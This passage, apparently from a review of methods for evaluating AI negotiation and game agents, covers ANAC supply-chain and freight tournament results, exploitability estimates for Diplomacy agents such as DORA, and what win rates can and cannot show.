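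Hand-written strategies did better in the supply-chain league, where agents run factories and negotiate with many suppliers and customers at once. In 2025 the organisers supplied ready-made environments for reinforcement learning, but strategies built on knowledge of the game won both tracks for the second year running. The most successful entry in the Standard track based its minimum prices on expected production and storage costs.

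In the freight tournament, nine types of agent, some learned and some hand-written, played both shippers and carriers under three market conditions. In the balanced market, all nine types took part on each side for 400 negotiations. In each of the other two conditions, two types were missing from one side, and the tournament covered all 36 possible missing pairs. A carrier's margin is the price it gets minus the route's average price, or 0 if it finds no shipper. Each cell below gives the share of negotiations in which the carrier found a shipper, followed by its average margin.

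| Carrier | Balanced | Few carriers | Few shippers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, trained one-on-one | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Reinforcement learning, trained against rivals | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
| Imitates a stronger program | 79%, $99 | 84%, $112 | 62%, $65 |
| Calculates its best offer | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| Simple rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

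The policy trained one-on-one had practised against five of the hand-designed types, all of which were also in the tournament, but it had never competed with other carriers for a shipper. Testing it against held-out partners one at a time would probably not have revealed the problem.

With few shippers, the policy that fell from 62 to 16 percent still earned slightly more than the policy trained against rivals, because an idle truck costs nothing under the scoring rule. If an idle truck cost the carrier more than about $6 per negotiation, the policy trained against rivals would earn more. The simple rules, by contrast, almost always found a customer but lost money in every condition.

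The researchers attribute the weak earnings of the policy trained against rivals to an input that describes its other negotiations. The input never varied in training, and the tournament software held it at the same neutral value, so the policy could not take its other options into account. As a shipper, it opened at about 94 percent of the highest price it could pay, and carriers accepted immediately. Its reward may also have contributed. In training, it lost 0.5 points when a negotiation ended without a deal, on a scale where the best possible price earned 1. The one-on-one policy had no such penalty. The offline Craigslist seller also closed more deals when its penalty for failure was larger. None of the experiments tests the two explanations separately.

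For each role and condition, the researchers compared all 36 pairs of the nine agents. If the agents were equally good, about two of the 36 differences would look significant by chance at the 5 percent level, so the researchers required the smallest p-value to fall below 0.05/36, the next below 0.05/35, and so on. Among shippers in the market with few carriers, none of the 36 differences passed, although the same agents differed clearly in the other two markets. A tie between two negotiators can therefore reflect the test conditions more than the negotiators' skill. The study's error margins also cover only chance variation in the negotiations, because it tested one trained policy of each kind.

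Competitions can also be undemanding tests, even when the entrants are strong. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* cites work by Dave de Jonge (2022) on MiCRO, a strategy that does no learning and builds no model of its opponent. MiCRO outperformed the strongest entries from four years of ANAC by exploiting regularities in the competition's scenarios.

### Opponents trained to win

Several of the seven agents trained against a frozen partner and then reported how well they did against it. Researchers who study games use the same procedure for another purpose, to find out how weak the frozen partner is. Gray and colleagues define the exploitability of a policy $\pi$ as

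$$e(\pi) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\max_{\pi_i'} v_i(\pi_i', \pi_{-i}) - v_i(\pi)\right)$$

Here $N$ is the number of players and $v_i(\pi)$ is player $i$'s average score when everyone follows $\pi$. The first term in the brackets is the best average score that player $i$ could reach by switching to some other policy $\pi_i'$ while the others keep to $\pi$. Nobody can calculate that best score in a game as large as Diplomacy, so researchers estimate it in four steps:

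1. They put frozen copies of the agent in every seat but one.
2. They put a new network in the empty seat, often as a copy of the frozen agent so that it starts with competent play.
3. They train the new network by ordinary reinforcement learning. The frozen agents never change, so they are simply part of its environment, as dice would be.
4. They measure its score and subtract what an ordinary copy would get in that seat.

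The answer is a lower bound, because a longer or better training run might find a stronger opponent.

Gray and colleagues trained six such opponents against each of two agents. The opponents averaged at least 54 percent against the group's imitation policy, which had beaten the even share when playing six DipNets, so its exploitability is at least about 40 points. They averaged 42 percent against SearchBot's fast imitator, an exploitability of about 28 points.

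Bakhtin and colleagues made training fast enough for the opponent to practise against DORA itself, including its search, instead of an imitator. In one method, the opponent had no access to DORA's inner workings and learned only from the results of its moves. In the other, it started with DORA's own networks and continued DORA's training procedure, modified to look for the best reply to DORA. This test produced the opponent that won 90.5 percent of its games against DORA, even though DORA scored 87 percent against top human players.

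These Diplomacy agents exchanged no messages, and none of the seven studies trained an opponent to beat its main agent in conversation. Some of their results do show how exploitable the baselines were. In Deal or No Deal, two imitation models playing each other scored about 5.5 points each, while the reinforcement learning agent with rollouts scored 8.3 against the same model. The imitation model was therefore exploitable by at least 2.8 points out of 10. The agent's results with people show that this margin implied little about its skill.

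This interpretation weakens the Catan result less, because the agent trained only against random traders did almost as well. At most about 4 points of the advantage can therefore come from habits peculiar to the rule-based traders.

The Craigslist hybrid did well with people, but a buyer can exploit it more quickly than by waiting for it to split the difference. As a seller, it accepts any final offer down to its bottom line, so a buyer could get the $275 television by immediately entering a final offer of $192.50. On the study's scale, the seller's utility would be $(192.50 - 233.50)/41.50$, or about −0.99, compared with the hybrid's average of 0.23 with people. An opponent that learned by trial and error would probably find this out too, by entering lower and lower final offers.

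Exploitability has to be interpreted carefully in bargaining. Any opponent can reduce an agent's score to that of a failed deal by refusing everything, so the agent's lowest possible score doesn't measure its skill. How much an opponent can gain for itself is a better measure, but it can still favour a poor negotiator. The stubborn Craigslist agent closed only 22 percent of its negotiations, yet it leaves an opponent little to exploit, since the opponent can only pay its price or walk away. Anthony and colleagues make the same point about Diplomacy, where seven players could follow a fixed script and unite against anyone who departed from it, which would make them hard to exploit even if they were bad at the game.

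How exploitable an agent appears also depends on the opponent used to exploit it. Anthony and colleagues used one standard type of opponent to compare agents on equal terms, and also tested each agent against the strongest opponent they found for it. Against the standard type, agents from two of their reinforcement learning methods were less exploitable than the supervised agent. Against the strongest opponents, the difference was less clear.

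### What win rates do well

Win rates can be measured over many simulated games, which matters a good deal when chance plays a large part. The 2015 study simulated 10,000 games for each pairing, while the 2017 study recruited for 16 weeks and got 62 games with people. Researchers who can test only with people may have to choose between designs whose results differ by less than the margin of error.

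Win rates are also objective, because the rules of the game determine who won. Ratings of how human or persuasive an agent seems depend on the raters, and some recent negotiation studies use a language model for part of the scoring. Anyone with the software can check a win rate, though it can still mislead.

Results against the same opponent are roughly comparable. Three learned Catan traders won 53, 33 and 25 percent of their games against three rule-based JSettlers players with the same improvements, so the 2015 agent was clearly the strongest of the three against those players. The settings also have to match, since JSettlers agents made ten times as many offers in the 2015 games as in the 2013 simulations.

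A fixed field can also show that progress has stopped. From 2020, every finalist in ANAC's supply-chain league had beaten the previous year's winner. In 2025 the 2024 winner of the OneShot track still had the highest score, 1.0915 against 1.0896 for the best new entry, and only one new entry in the Standard track beat the previous winner. Without the old winners in the field, the organisers would have seen new champions and might have assumed they were better.

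Win rates against programs sometimes predict results against people, too. Playing against six copies of DipNet, Gray and colleagues' imitation policy scored 20.2 percent and SearchBot scored 51.1 percent, while another DipNet would average 14.3 percent. The two championship finalists who tried to beat these three programs also found DipNet the easiest and SearchBot the hardest. They played DipNet first and SearchBot last with each of the seven powers, so they did worst against SearchBot despite having had the most practice by then.
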